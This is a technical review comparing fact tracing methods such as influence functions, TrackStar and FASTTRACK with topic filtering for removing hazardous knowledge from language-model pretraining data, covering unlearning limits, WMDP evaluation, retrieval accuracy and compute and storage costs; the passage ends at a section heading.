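# Fact Tracing versus Topic Filtering for Removing Hazardous Knowledge from Training Data

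## Two ways to choose what to remove from training data

A large language model gets most of its factual knowledge from pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training. It learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a pretraining corpus, a collection of documents that can run to trillions of tokens. Some of those documents contain hazardous knowledge, meaning information that could materially help someone cause mass harm. To keep that knowledge out of a model, a developer can remove text from the corpus before training begins. The common approach is topic filtering, which deletes text about dangerous subjects. Fact tracing is a narrower approach that looks for the training documents behind one particular fact and deletes only those. Cheng, Bae and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution (TDA)*, listed better data filtering among the benefits they expected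 from tracing tools.

### How a model picks up a fact

A single document rarely determines whether a model knows something. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) wrote passages about invented subjects, such as a fortieth government of Mars, and inserted them as they continued training OLMo, a model whose partly trained versions are public. After every training step, they measured the probability the model gave to the correct ending of a test sentence. The probability jumped after each exposure, then fell as training continued on other text. They argue that a model acquires a fact by accumulating these small gains faster than it forgets them. Ten identical copies of a passage produced bigger jumps than ten paraphrases, but the gains also faded faster, and after 2,000 steps the two approaches had about the same effect.

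How often a fact appears therefore matters a good deal. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.93 between the logarithm of a fact's frequency in the corpus and the chance of correct recall, and *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) combines topic frequency with model size in one predictive formula. But in the experiments of *LMEnt* (2025), models learned some facts that appeared ten times or fewer and forgot some that appeared more than a thousand times. If deletion misses a few copies of a fact, a model will often not learn the fact from them, but it sometimes will.

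### Why delete text before training

Developers have cheaper options than editing the corpus. They can train a finished model to refuse dangerous requests, though users keep finding prompts that get round the refusals. They can also apply unlearning, which is further training meant to erase knowledge the model already has. Deeb and Roger (2024) tested whether unlearning erases the knowledge in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They applied unlearning to a set of facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of twentieth-century events, then retrained the model on four fifths of them and asked about the rest. The model recovered 88% of its original accuracy on the remaining facts, whereas it could only have guessed if they had been erased. Most of the knowledge had therefore stayed in the weights.

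Models can recover erased knowledge without further training on related material. *BLUR* (2025) describes models that regained biosecurity knowledge after fine-tuning (a short further round of training) on general-purpose text. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) contrasts this with a model retrained without the unwanted data, which ideally recovers nothing. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) found that unrelated fine-tuning moved the weights along the same line that erasure had moved them. A possible explanation is that fine-tuning reverses the erasure, which fits this result better than random drift does.

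Researchers are therefore interested in keeping hazardous material out of training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that this is ten times as effective as later defences at resisting adversarial fine-tuning, but warns that it may also reduce beneficial capabilities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* asks for shared filters to remove weapons-relevant content from pretraining data. The case for removal is strongest for open-weight models, because anyone can download and retrain their parameters.

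One objection, raised by Deeb and Roger themselves, is that filtering a corpus and rerunning pretraining is impractical because the datasets are so large. This applies to repairing an existing model, but a developer about to train a new one only has to add the filtering step. A more lasting problem is that outsiders can put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the model on it or pasting it into the prompt. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) resisted long fine-tuning attacks but could still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt, since removal limits only what a model brings to a task from its own weights.

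### What counts as hazardous

Very little of the relevant text gives direct instructions for making a weapon. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) sorts knowledge into three levels of hazard. General biology and general computer security are green, and a model should keep them. Expert-level virology and the groundwork for finding software vulnerabilities are yellow. Knowledge directly usable in an attack is red. The paper proposes removing yellow knowledge to put red knowledge out of reach.

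Most yellow knowledge is dual-use, meaning that it also has legitimate uses. Research on viral vectors, for example, supports gene therapy, and Li and colleagues concede that erasing security knowledge may harm defenders as much as attackers. Somebody has to decide what to remove, whichever deletion method is used. O'Brien and colleagues openly declined to address this problem and took an existing benchmark as their target. Fact tracing also requires this decision, because somebody must list the dangerous facts. It misses any fact left off the list, but a topic filter can still catch it.

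### Target, signal and unit

Deciding between filtering and tracing involves three choices, which can vary independently. The target is what the developer wants the model not to know, either a whole topic or a single fact. The signal is the evidence for deleting a given piece of text, which may be what the text says or its estimated effect on the model. The unit is how much text the developer deletes at once, whether a document, a passage or a token.

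The test set in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) includes the harmless fact that Carleton College is in the USA. If a developer wanted a model not to know this, a keyword list would remove every document with, say, two or more terms typical of writing about American colleges. A classifier, a small separate model trained on labelled examples, would score each document for that subject and delete those above a threshold. A text search would look for documents that share the fact's words, giving more weight to rare words such as "Carleton". An influence function would use gradients, the adjustments to the model's parameters computed from each text, to estimate how the probability of the answer "USA" would change if a given document had been given less weight in training.

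| Method | Usual target | Signal | Usual unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | Topic | Words in the text | Document |
| Trained classifier | Topic | Content of the text, scored by a separate model | Document, sometimes token |
| Text search | One fact | Overlap with the wording of the fact | Document or passage |
| Influence function | One fact, or any measurable behaviour | Estimated effect on the model | Document, sometimes token |

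The table describes usual practice, and there are exceptions. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) discusses an experiment that used influence functions to target toxicity rather than a single fact. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) still targeted a broad topic and used the content of the text as the signal, but filtered tokens instead of documents. If their models do better, the improvement is due to the smaller unit and should not be counted as a success for tracing.

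Some evidence favours choosing broad targets for removal. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) survey the experiments so far in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* and conclude that filtering out entire scientific or engineering domains can build durable safeguards, while filtering out more niche science topics does not. They also warn that developers disclose too little about their filters for precise comparison.

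Tracing methods differ in whether they look for supporting or influential documents. Supporting documents state or entail the fact, while influential documents made the model more likely to state it, even if they don't contain it. The two sets only partly overlap. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues found that plain text search was better at retrieving supporting documents and that their gradient-based method was better at retrieving influential ones. Some influential documents only reinforced general patterns the model had learned about common names or types of relation. A page about another American college, for example, might raise the probability of "USA" without mentioning Carleton. Deleting it might weaken the unwanted answer, but would also remove harmless knowledge about that college. With content search, on the other hand, removing a text that resembles the query may not change the model's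 answer much, as Cheng and colleagues point out.

On the choice of what unit of text to remove, Rathi and Radford cite GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that learned basic French from occasional fragments in its English training documents. Preventing this by deleting whole documents would have meant losing a lot of good English text. Removing smaller units avoids that loss if the method can find the fragments. Matlin and colleagues add that the unit scored should match the unit removed, because the effect of deleting a group of documents is not the sum of their individual scores.

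### Precision, recall and benign loss

Precision and recall measure how well any of these methods picks documents. Precision is the share of the removed text that needed removal. Recall is the share of the text needing removal that the method removed.

In a hypothetical example, a corpus has 1,000,000 documents, of which 1,000 state unwanted facts. A broad filter removes 80,000 documents, including 980 of the 1,000. Its recall is 980/1,000, or 98%, and its precision is 980/80,000, or about 1.2%. A tracer removes 1,500 documents, including 700 of the 1,000, for a recall of 70% and a precision of 700/1,500, or about 47%. The filter removes 79,020 harmless documents and leaves 20 unwanted ones in the corpus, while the tracer removes 800 harmless documents and leaves 300 unwanted ones.

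The filter in the example is realistic. The keyword list that O'Brien and colleagues built had about 98% recall on their labelled test sets and flagged 8.4% of the documents in the real pretraining corpus. Its measured precision was much higher than 1.2%, at 58% on one test set and 44% on another that mixed in ordinary web pages. But precision depends on how common the unwanted documents are, and they are far rarer on the open web than in a test set built to contain them, so the list's precision should be lower there.

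The number of documents removed does not determine what the trained model will know. Suppose the 1,000 documents state 100 facts, with ten documents for each fact. A tracer with 70% recall might delete every copy of 70 facts, or seven of the ten copies of all 100 facts. In the second case, the model could still learn all 100. Similarly, losing 79,020 harmless documents may make no difference if the rest of the corpus repeats their content. The loss that matters is benign loss, the useful knowledge or ability that a model lacks because harmless text was removed along with the hazardous text.

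The direct way to test a removal is to retrain the model on the reduced corpus and measure what it no longer knows or does. Experimenters measure both a forget set, the knowledge they want to remove, and a retain set, the knowledge they want to keep. Rathi and Radford tried to remove medicine and keep biology. Retraining takes a lot of compute, though, and Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues judged the usual leave-out-and-retrain experiments intractable at the full scale of pretraining. Much of the evidence on tracing therefore consists of retrieval scores, which measure whether a method found the right documents but not the effect of deleting them.

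### WMDP as a yardstick

Researchers often use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) for the forget set. Li and colleagues released it in 2024 as a public set of four-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The original paper counts 4,157 questions, but *ICCU* (2026) lists 1,273 in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry, for a total of 3,668. The questions cover only the yellow level. Their writers chose precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge, and removed sensitive and export-controlled material, so that the test would not help an attacker.

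This makes WMDP safe to publish, but it also makes it an indirect measure. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by EleutherAI, which ran the filtering experiments of the same name, describes the biology part as testing prerequisite knowledge. Li and colleagues conclude that a model that scores badly probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but one that scores well may still be unable to combine what it knows.

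Its biology questions are also easy to guess. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They also showed three language models the answer options without the questions. Each model got at least half right, and all three were right on the same 405 of the 1,273 items. A model trained on unfiltered text scored 53% on the full set but only 43% on the other 868 items. So a filtered model that scores 35% or 40% on the full test may know very little of the subject. O'Brien and colleagues therefore report results on the 868 harder items, and on a version that scores each answer separately so the model cannot compare them.

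WMDP is also a limited test of fact tracing because its questions sample a subject, and the score does not show which individual facts a model has lost. Deeb and Roger found that some questions draw on the same piece of information and others test skill, so they had to filter the questions before treating them as separate facts.

To test whether filtering preserved knowledge of harmless biology, O'Brien and colleagues used high-school and college questions from MMLU, a general test covering 57 subjects. They reasonably left out its virology and medical genomics questions, which overlap too much with WMDP. The score is therefore weak evidence about legitimate expert knowledge close to the hazard, which a broad filter is most likely to damage.

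### What would count as an improvement

The invented tracer has far better precision and far worse recall than the filter, but this doesn't show which is better, because they sit at different points on the trade-off between the two measures. A fair comparison would first tighten the filter, for example by raising a classifier's threshold, until it also caught only 700 of the 1,000 unwanted documents. The tracer would be better if the filter then removed 10,000 documents in total, but if the filter removed only 1,200, it would be the better tool and would also need less compute.

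Fact tracing improves on topic filtering if retrained models lose less benign knowledge for the same removal of hazardous knowledge, or lose more hazardous knowledge for the same benign loss. Rathi and Radford apply this standard when they call their token filter a Pareto improvement on document filtering, meaning that it reduces unwanted capability by the same amount with less damage to wanted capabilities. Tracing must also achieve its gain with a reasonable amount of resources. Matlin and colleagues would count everything tracing uses, including the computation spent finding what to remove, and would give the less demanding methods the same budget to use as they like.

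The room for improvement depends on how much harm broad filters do. EleutherAI reports that removing roughly a tenth of the training data hardly changed scores on most general benchmarks, and judged that filtering too little is a more common concern than filtering too much. If that holds generally, a more precise method could prevent little further loss of benign knowledge, and tracing would need to catch hazardous text that filters miss to be worth using. But the benchmarks behind that judgement leave out virology, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their filters may affect models in ways standard tests do not detect.

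## How well tracing methods find the documents behind a fact

Some methods for finding the documents behind a fact search only the text. Others use the trained model, and nearly all of these are derived from the influence function.

### The influence function

Ranking a whole corpus by retraining would take one training run per document. The influence function replaces these runs with a calculation on the trained model.

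In the Carleton College example, the query q is the prompt "Carleton College is located in the following country:" with the answer "USA", and d is a document in the corpus. The calculation has four steps.

1. Compute the gradient of the loss on the query, ∇L(q). The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to "USA", so it falls as the answer becomes more likely. The gradient lists how fast the loss would change if each parameter of the model changed.
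2. Compute the gradient of the loss on the document, ∇L(d), in the same way. It shows which way training on this document pushes each parameter.
3. Correct for curvature. The Hessian, H, is a matrix that records how sharply the average training loss bends as the parameters change. Where it bends sharply, the rest of the corpus holds the parameters in place and one document can hardly move them. Multiplying ∇L(d) by the inverse of H turns the document's push into an estimate of how far the trained parameters would actually shift.
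4. Multiply the query's gradient by that shift, parameter by parameter, and add up the results.

The whole score is

influence(d, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d)

Dividing the score by the number of training documents gives the predicted rise in the query's loss after deleting document d. A large positive score means the model would be less likely to answer "USA" without d.

Accounting for curvature can change which document ranks first. Suppose a model has two parameters, and the query's gradient is (3, 1), document A's is (2, 0) and document B's is (0, 2). Multiplying the gradients directly gives A a score of 6 and B a score of 2. But if the curvature is 10 for the first parameter and 1 for the second, dividing by it lowers A's score to 0.6 and leaves B's at 2, so B ranks first.

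Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that the formula assumes training has reached a true minimum of the loss, but developers rarely train a language model that far. The usual fixes make the matrix invertible, but they also shift the result away from the effect of leaving a document out. The effect of removing one document also varies with the randomness of training, so even an exact calculation would have problems.

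The Hessian is also far too big to compute. It has a row and a column for every parameter, so a model with 8 billion parameters would need about 6 × 10¹⁹ entries. EK-FAC, one of the main approximations, treats each layer separately and approximates its curvature using two much smaller matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this replaces a matrix of 280 trillion entries with two of 17 million each. Another pass over the training data then corrects the scale of the result. Sindlinger and colleagues saw no clear benefit from this correction and used the simpler version, K-FAC.

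### From a shortlist to a full search

Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) built FTRACE, the first quantitative benchmark for fact tracing, in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*. They further trained an existing model, mT5, on Wikipedia sentences labeled with the facts they state, then tested whether tracing methods could find the sentences behind a given fact. For comparison, they ran BM25, the standard form of keyword search, which doesn't use the model.

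The main measure was mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by the position of the first supporting document in the results, averaged over all queries. For three queries whose first supporting documents appear in positions 1, 4 and 20, the score is (1 + 0.25 + 0.05)/3, or 0.43.

Scoring every sentence with gradients would have taken too much compute, so the methods ranked a shortlist for each query. It contained all the supporting sentences plus about 300 distractors (the top 100 results from BM25, 100 sentences with the same answer and 100 random ones). BM25 scored the same on the shortlist as in a full search, so using the shortlist could only help the tracing methods. BM25 still scored highest, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.78. TracIn, a tracing method that omits the curvature correction and adds up gradient products from several points in training, reached 0.62, and the best combination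 of methods reached 0.68.

Part of BM25's lead came from shared wording. Akyürek and colleagues also built a synthetic test about invented entities whose names switch between Arabic and Roman numerals, so a query and its supporting texts often share few words. On that test, TracIn scored a perfect 1.00 and BM25 scored 0.88.

Scores on a shortlist of 300 turned out to be a poor predictor of scores in a full search. TRAK, a later method, uses random projection to compress each gradient into a much shorter vector, which makes larger searches practical. When Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues reproduced TRAK on the small setting, its mean reciprocal rank was 0.401. The score fell to 0.001 when they ran it on all 19.6 million sentences in their Wikipedia collection. They attribute the drop to two design choices. TRAK weights each text as a whole when it should weight each token, and it does not adjust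 for the length of the gradient vectors, so texts with unusually large gradients rank highly for many different queries. There are far more such texts among 19.6 million sentences than among 300 distractors.

### How TrackStar works

Chang and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed a method, TrackStar, to search an entire pretraining corpus. It turns every training passage and every query into a vector of 65,536 numbers.

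1. Optimizer correction. TrackStar computes the gradient of the loss and divides each entry by that entry's typical size, which the training software has already estimated. Otherwise a few parameters with habitually large gradients would dominate the comparison.
2. Random projection. It multiplies the gradient by random matrices that shrink it from billions of entries to 65,536 while roughly preserving how similar any two gradients are. Each passage needs this treatment only once, and the stored vector then serves every later query.
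3. Task-specific curvature. It applies a curvature correction that mixes statistics from the training passages with statistics from the queries. Many queries share phrasing such as "is located in the following country", and without this step the search tends to return passages that merely resemble the template. The mixture turns down roughly the 1,000 strongest components that the queries have in common.
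4. Unit normalization. It scales each vector to length 1, so that a passage can't rank highly just because its gradient is large.

A passage's score is the dot product of its vector and the query's vector, which is highest when the two point in the same direction. The search compares the query with every passage, without a keyword shortlist, and returns the nearest neighbours, the passages whose vectors are closest to the query's. However, the stored vectors take up tens of terabytes.

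Normalization made the largest difference. In a search over the 19.6 million sentences, uncorrected gradients had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.064. Normalization alone raised this to 0.266, and the full method reached 0.365. BM25 scored 0.592 on the same search.

### Results on a full pretraining corpus

For the main experiment, Chang and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on C4, a public collection of web text with 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages. They then traced 5,415 facts, chosen to range from rare to very common in C4. C4 has no labels showing which passages state which facts, so a second language model judged whether each retrieved passage supported the fact. In a manual check, 13% of its acceptances and 11% of its rejections were wrong.

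A test called a tail-patch measured influence by training the finished model for a single step on one retrieved passage and recording the change in the probability of the correct answer. The final score averaged this change over the top ten passages for each fact and then over all the facts. The comparison also included Gecko, a separate neural network that searches by similarity of meaning.

| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Rise in the answer's probability after one step |
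|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Gecko | 0.636 | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | 2.11% |
| TrackStar without curvature correction | 0.252 | 39.3% | 1.95% |
| TrackStar without curvature correction or normalization | 0.003 | 1.5% | 0.04% |

TrackStar places a supporting passage in the top ten of 365 million for half the facts, while BM25, a keyword search, does so for five facts in six. But on the one-step test, TrackStar's passages have about two and a half times the effect of BM25's. TrackStar's choices also had more effect in the Wikipedia search, where training on a sentence it picked raised the answer's probability by 0.90%, compared with 0.52% for a sentence labelled as stating the fact.

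The one-step result may not show how deleting passages would affect a model. TrackStar picks passages whose gradients resemble the query's, so a training step on one of them should raise the answer's probability almost by construction. The test also adds a passage to a model that has already seen it twice, whereas a model trained after deletion never sees it.

### Influential documents that do not state the fact

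For facts whose two names appear together in 100 to 1,000 passages of C4, close to 40% of the top ten passages TrackStar retrieved supported the fact. About another 40% matched at least part of one of the names. Chang and colleagues found several kinds of passages among those that did not support the fact.

Some top-ranked passages share a name with the fact. For the fact that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was a biography of a different Alemayehu, a professor who writes about Ethiopia. The model may have been guessing the city from the name. Other passages share only the type of relation. For the fact that Disneyland is named after Walt Disney, the top passage explained that Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw. The model learns from such a passage that places are often named after people, and it can infer the person's name from the word "Disneyland".

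A few passages contained one step of an inference. When asked for the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema, the model answered "Dutch", and the top passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam. Other passages were irrelevant, such as the podcast listing about comics and films that ranked first for the city where Cadillac began. Long or repetitive pages are especially likely to rank highly by mistake, because a weak resemblance repeated many times can add up to a high score.

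The documents that influence a model's answer and the documents that support the fact overlap more as models improve. Chang and colleagues compared models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and TrackStar's mean reciprocal rank rose with both model size and the amount of training. Larger models seem to rely more on text that states a fact and less on guesses from names. But the gap between influential and supporting documents was still wide at 8 billion parameters, and the experiments do not show how much of it would remain in the far larger models that developers now train.

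Sindlinger and colleagues tested the same question under tighter control. They trained one small model on English Wikipedia and another on a copy without the sentences that mention both names in a fact. For less common names, they also removed sentences that mention just one. They then kept only the 261 facts that the full model knew and the reduced model did not, so the missing sentences must have made the difference. Of the ten sentences K-FAC ranked most influential for each fact, only 19% mentioned both names, and 66% mentioned just one. About a fifth were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute this noise to unit normalization, the correction TrackStar needed to work at full scale, because it gives a single name a lot of weight in a very short text.

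A sentence that mentions only Paris may well help a model learn that Paris is the capital of France. But deleting every such sentence would in effect filter out the topic of Paris, which tracing was meant to avoid.

### Why recall at ten is not removal recall

The 84.5% and 51.5% in the table are scores for "recall at ten". Chang and colleagues count a fact as a success if at least one of the top ten passages supports it. The name is misleading for anyone interested in deletion because, for removal, recall should mean the share of all supporting passages that the method finds.

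Suppose 400 passages state a fact and a search puts one of them in the top ten. The search counts as a full success for that fact, but deleting the passage would leave 399 others. Even if all ten results stated the fact, they would cover only 2.5% of the 400 passages. For the most common facts in Chang and colleagues' sample, both names appeared together in more than 100,000 passages of C4. Mean reciprocal rank has the same limitation because it depends only on the position of the first supporting document. BM25's better scores therefore don't show that a keyword search could remove a fact from a corpus either.

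On the synthetic half of FTRACE, TracIn had a perfect mean reciprocal rank, and on average 99.5% of its top ten results were correct. But its recall, which Akyürek and colleagues defined as a share of all the examples that taught the fact, was only 8%.

Taking more results helps only if the remaining supporting documents rank fairly high. In an earlier study cited by Sindlinger and colleagues, Ruis and colleagues applied EK-FAC to models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters and found supporting documents among the top 500 results in only 30% to 55% of cases. A developer also has to decide where to stop, and the influence score does not distinguish supporting documents from other harmless pages about someone called Alemayehu.

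### Using a language model to check support

A language model can separate texts that support a fact from those that are merely similar by reading them. *FASTTRACK* (Chen, Kang and colleagues, 2024) does this in two stages. The first stage, run once before any query arrives, groups the training texts into clusters by similarity of meaning and has a language model label each cluster with keywords. The second stage, run for each query, picks the clusters with matching keywords and has a language model mark each text in them as supporting the fact or not.

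FASTTRACK returns a set of documents to delete rather than a ranking, so its recall measures how much of the supporting text would be removed. Chen and colleagues tested it on 100 FTRACE queries with a pool of 10,000 texts. It had a recall of 69% and a precision of 81%, compared with 52% and 49% for BM25 at its best cutoff. TracIn found about 1% of the supporting texts.

The reading stage is most useful where texts contradict each other. In another test on Wikipedia revisions, one query stated that a company's network reached more than 100 million people a month. BM25 gave second place to a sentence that put the figure at over 95 million, because the wording was nearly identical. BM25 also did much worse after Chen and colleagues paraphrased the FTRACE queries.

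Most of the supporting texts that FASTTRACK missed never reached the language model. Keyword matching skipped some of the clusters that contained them, so recall could not have exceeded 83% even if the model had made no mistakes. Using a single clustering instead of three lowered that limit to 65%. The language model also made errors, in one case failing to connect the President of the Executive Yuan with the Premier of Taiwan, which are two titles for the same official. A developer looking for hazardous facts could expect such misses quite often in technical fields, where one thing may have several names.

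The largest pool Chen and colleagues tested had 100,000 texts, while C4 has more than 3,000 times as many. They also built their pools to contain the supporting texts for every query. Such texts are much rarer in a real corpus, so the same error rate would produce many more false positives for each correct result. FASTTRACK also doesn't use the model whose knowledge the developer wants to limit. It selects documents by their content, as a topic filter does, but targets a single fact.

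### Accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Recent tests measure recall more usefully, but the standard tracing methods still do poorly. *DATE-LM* (2025) took 285 facts from FTRACE, mixed ten supporting examples for each with 5,000 irrelevant ones, and counted how many of the ten appeared in the top 50 results. On two models with about 1 billion parameters each, BM25 found 78% and 86% of the supporting examples. The gradient method EK-FAC found 13% and 9%, and no other gradient method found more than 23%.

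Keyword search loses much of this advantage when the wording changes. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (*DataDignity*, 2026) trained nine open-weight models on 3,537 fake encyclopedia articles, which they wrote to make word overlap a weaker clue to the source. The best existing retrieval method had an average recall at ten of 37.3%. A scoring model they trained for the task reached 52.2%, so it still missed about half of the source documents, even with known sources and only a few thousand candidates.

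In the controlled test by Sindlinger and colleagues, at most 26% of the top ten sentences mentioned both names when the model was trained on Wikipedia, and at most 35% when it was trained on a different corpus. TrackStar did best on facts, with K-FAC close behind. The models were about the size of GPT-2. If influence and support converge as models grow, tracing should work better on larger ones.

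Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the most encouraging result in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as that a made-up function always returns a certain value, and wrote between 1 and 50 documents for each. For a fact taught by N documents, they measured the share of those documents that appeared in the top N results. This is removal recall when the method may delete only N documents, which is a fair limit. With 50 facts, EK-FAC found 70% of the documents when each fact had one and 45% when each had 50, which suggests that repetition weakens the signal. Adding short decoys that copied the query's phrasing but concerned a different function cut its average to 6%. BM25 averaged 96% with the decoys, because the functions had distinctive names.

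Yu and colleagues attributed the failure to the way these methods combine tokens. Only a few tokens in a document carry the fact, and averaging over the whole text dilutes their signal. The standard loss weakens it further. If the model gives a token probability p, the gradient of the standard loss is (1 − p) times the gradient of the negative log-odds, −log(p/(1 − p)). As the model learns a fact better, this factor shrinks, and the document that taught the fact stands out less. If the model predicts the crucial token with 99% confidence, for example, that token's gradient is a hundredth of its log-odds value.

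EK-FAC's recall on the invented functions rose to essentially 100%, with or without decoys, when it used the log-odds gradient for the training documents and scored each document by only its ten highest-scoring tokens. On a harder task, where the model had learned rules for sorting objects by their properties, EK-FAC's recall rose from 19% to 55%, while BM25's was 100%.

It is unclear whether this would work on a pretraining corpus. Yu and colleagues worked with fine-tuned models and at most 1.6 million training examples. Chang and colleagues examined why TRAK had failed over 19.6 million sentences and found that its log-odds gradients scored 0.001 in mean reciprocal rank. Rescaling the gradients token by token to restore the standard loss raised the score to 0.122. This is nearly the opposite of what Yu and colleagues found, although TRAK also lacked normalization and differed in other ways.

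They also ran a test that raises doubts about whether tracing methods should look for supporting documents. They picked 50 facts from FTRACE that an mT5 model had learned during fine-tuning, deleted some training examples, and fine-tuned the original model again on the rest. Deleting all 11,522 examples labelled as stating the facts lowered accuracy on them by only 9 percentage points. Deleting the same number of examples chosen by the improved EK-FAC lowered it by 46 points, even though these included just 28% of the labelled examples. Accuracy on other facts with the same relations also fell, by about 14 points, so EK-FAC had picked documents that taught the general pattern of an answer as well as the fact itself.

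The set-up may partly explain this gap. As Akyürek and colleagues note, mT5 was originally pretrained on all of Wikipedia, so it may already have partly learned these facts. If so, the labelled sentences added little new information, and fine-tuning mainly trained the model to produce the right kind of answer. A model trained from scratch without the 11,522 examples would not have had this earlier exposure to the facts.

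## What tracing and topic filtering cost on a full corpus

An accurate tracing method is only useful for removing hazardous knowledge if a developer can afford to run it on the whole corpus. O'Brien and colleagues published detailed compute figures for their topic filter, so their 550-billion-token corpus is a convenient scale for comparing the two approaches. Training a 6.9-billion-parameter model on it took about 15,632 chip-hours, where a chip-hour is one hour on a single H100, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI.

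### The topic filter

The corpus contained about 500 billion tokens of web text in 410 million documents, plus 50 billion tokens of selected text in 89 million documents for a final training phase. The filter first searched every document for 6,178 listed terms. This is plain string matching, so it runs on ordinary processors and is easy to divide among many machines. The search flagged 8.4% of the web documents and 9.4% of the selected ones, about 43 million in all. ModernBERT, a small classifier, was then run on only the flagged documents to determine which to delete.

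O'Brien and colleagues estimate that the filter took 2.6 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, or 0.83% of the 3.14 × 10²² used in training. About 70% of this went to preparation, mainly having larger language models write and label examples for the classifier. Running the finished classifier on the flagged documents took about 0.25% of training compute, so a developer who reused it on a new corpus would need much less compute. The estimate leaves out the keyword stage because it runs on ordinary processors and takes very little compute by comparison.

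The filter took far more chip time than these figures suggest. The run lasted about 1.5 days on 80 H100s, or 36 × 80 = 2,880 chip-hours, which is 18% of the training time. O'Brien and colleagues call it an "end-to-end" run, their term for filtering both parts of the corpus, so it presumably covered all 550 billion tokens. At the speed the chips reached in training, 0.83% of the operations would take only 130 chip-hours. O'Brien and colleagues don't explain the gap. But chips often sit idle while they wait for data, and a small classifier tends to use them less fully than a large model does. So 2,880 chip-hours is a cautious estimate of the chip time a topic filter needs.

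A developer can also skip the classifier and delete every flagged document. This removes more harmless text but needs no AI chips at all.

### A gradient for every document

Influence functions take more compute because they need a gradient for every document. Training a model with P parameters on D tokens takes about 6PD operations, of which 2PD run the text forward through the model and 4PD work backward through the layers to compute gradients. Updating the parameters adds little. Scoring a corpus requires the same forward and backward work, so it takes about as much compute as one more pass of training. For 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens, that comes to 2.3 × 10²² operations, or about 11,000 chip-hours at the speed O'Brien and colleagues measured. A classifier needs only the forward step, on a much smaller model and less than a tenth of the documents.

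Scoring usually takes longer than this minimum because influence scoring has to treat each document separately, while training can efficiently add up the gradients of a whole batch at once. Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, timed EK-FAC scoring for an experiment on toxic language. With a model of about 1 billion parameters, scoring a billion tokens took 145 hours on one H100. Batching and lower-precision arithmetic reduced this to 58 hours, and also replacing the model with a 160-million-parameter stand-in reduced it to 7.5 hours.

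If the cost grows in proportion to the amount of text, scoring 550 billion tokens would take:

- 145 × 550 = 79,750 chip-hours with the 1-billion-parameter model
- 58 × 550 = 31,900 chip-hours with the same model and faster arithmetic
- 7.5 × 550 = 4,125 chip-hours with the stand-in

The slowest version of fact tracing would take five times as long as training the 6.9-billion-parameter model, and the fastest would take about 1.4 times as long as the topic filter.

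Linear scaling like this gives only a rough estimate. Coalson and colleagues compared each token with a single averaged gradient for toxicity, whereas a list of separate facts needs a comparison for each fact. Some of the work, such as estimating curvature from a sample, need not grow with the corpus, but other work, such as moving data between machines, could grow faster than the corpus. Coalson and colleagues call influence estimation "prohibitively expensive" for models with hundreds of billions of parameters and trillions of training tokens.

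### Storing gradients for later queries

A developer can recompute the gradients for each new batch of queries or store them once and search them later. Li, Le and colleagues (2026) compared these options in *LoRIF*, using GPT-2 and 233,000 short passages of Wikipedia text. EK-FAC, which recomputes the gradients, took 20 hours to answer 487 queries. LoRIF, which stores them in compressed form, took 26 seconds and used 17 GiB (about 18 gigabytes) of storage.

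The faster search was less accurate. Li and colleagues retrained GPT-2 on random halves of the text and measured how well each method's scores predicted the results. The correlation was 0.39 for EK-FAC, 0.21 for this version of LoRIF, and 0.34 for a version of LoRIF that took up 511 GiB.

TrackStar also stores its gradients, and its index for the 160 billion tokens of C4 takes up 87 terabytes, or about 240 kilobytes for each of the 365 million passages. The average passage has 438 tokens, or roughly 2 kilobytes of text, so the index is over a hundred times the size of the corpus. Chang and colleagues found that longer gradient vectors were still improving results for their largest model when memory ran out.

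For a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, with passages of the same average length, the index would need about 8.2 petabytes (87 × 15,000/160 ≈ 8,200 terabytes). Its size depends on the number of passages, so splitting the text into 2,048-token passages would reduce it to about 1.7 petabytes, but the developer would then have to delete text in larger pieces.

Every search also has to read the whole index. Li and colleagues needed 13 minutes to search about 1.8 terabytes on one machine, using an older method that compresses gradients less. At that rate, searching 8.2 petabytes would take six weeks, though many machines could share the work.

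The slow step, building the index, happens only once. In a test on the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-3, Li and colleagues spent 68 hours indexing 2.2 million training examples, after which 1,000 queries took 36 seconds. If experts later thought of other dangerous facts, tracing them would take almost no extra time.

### Cheaper methods and open tools

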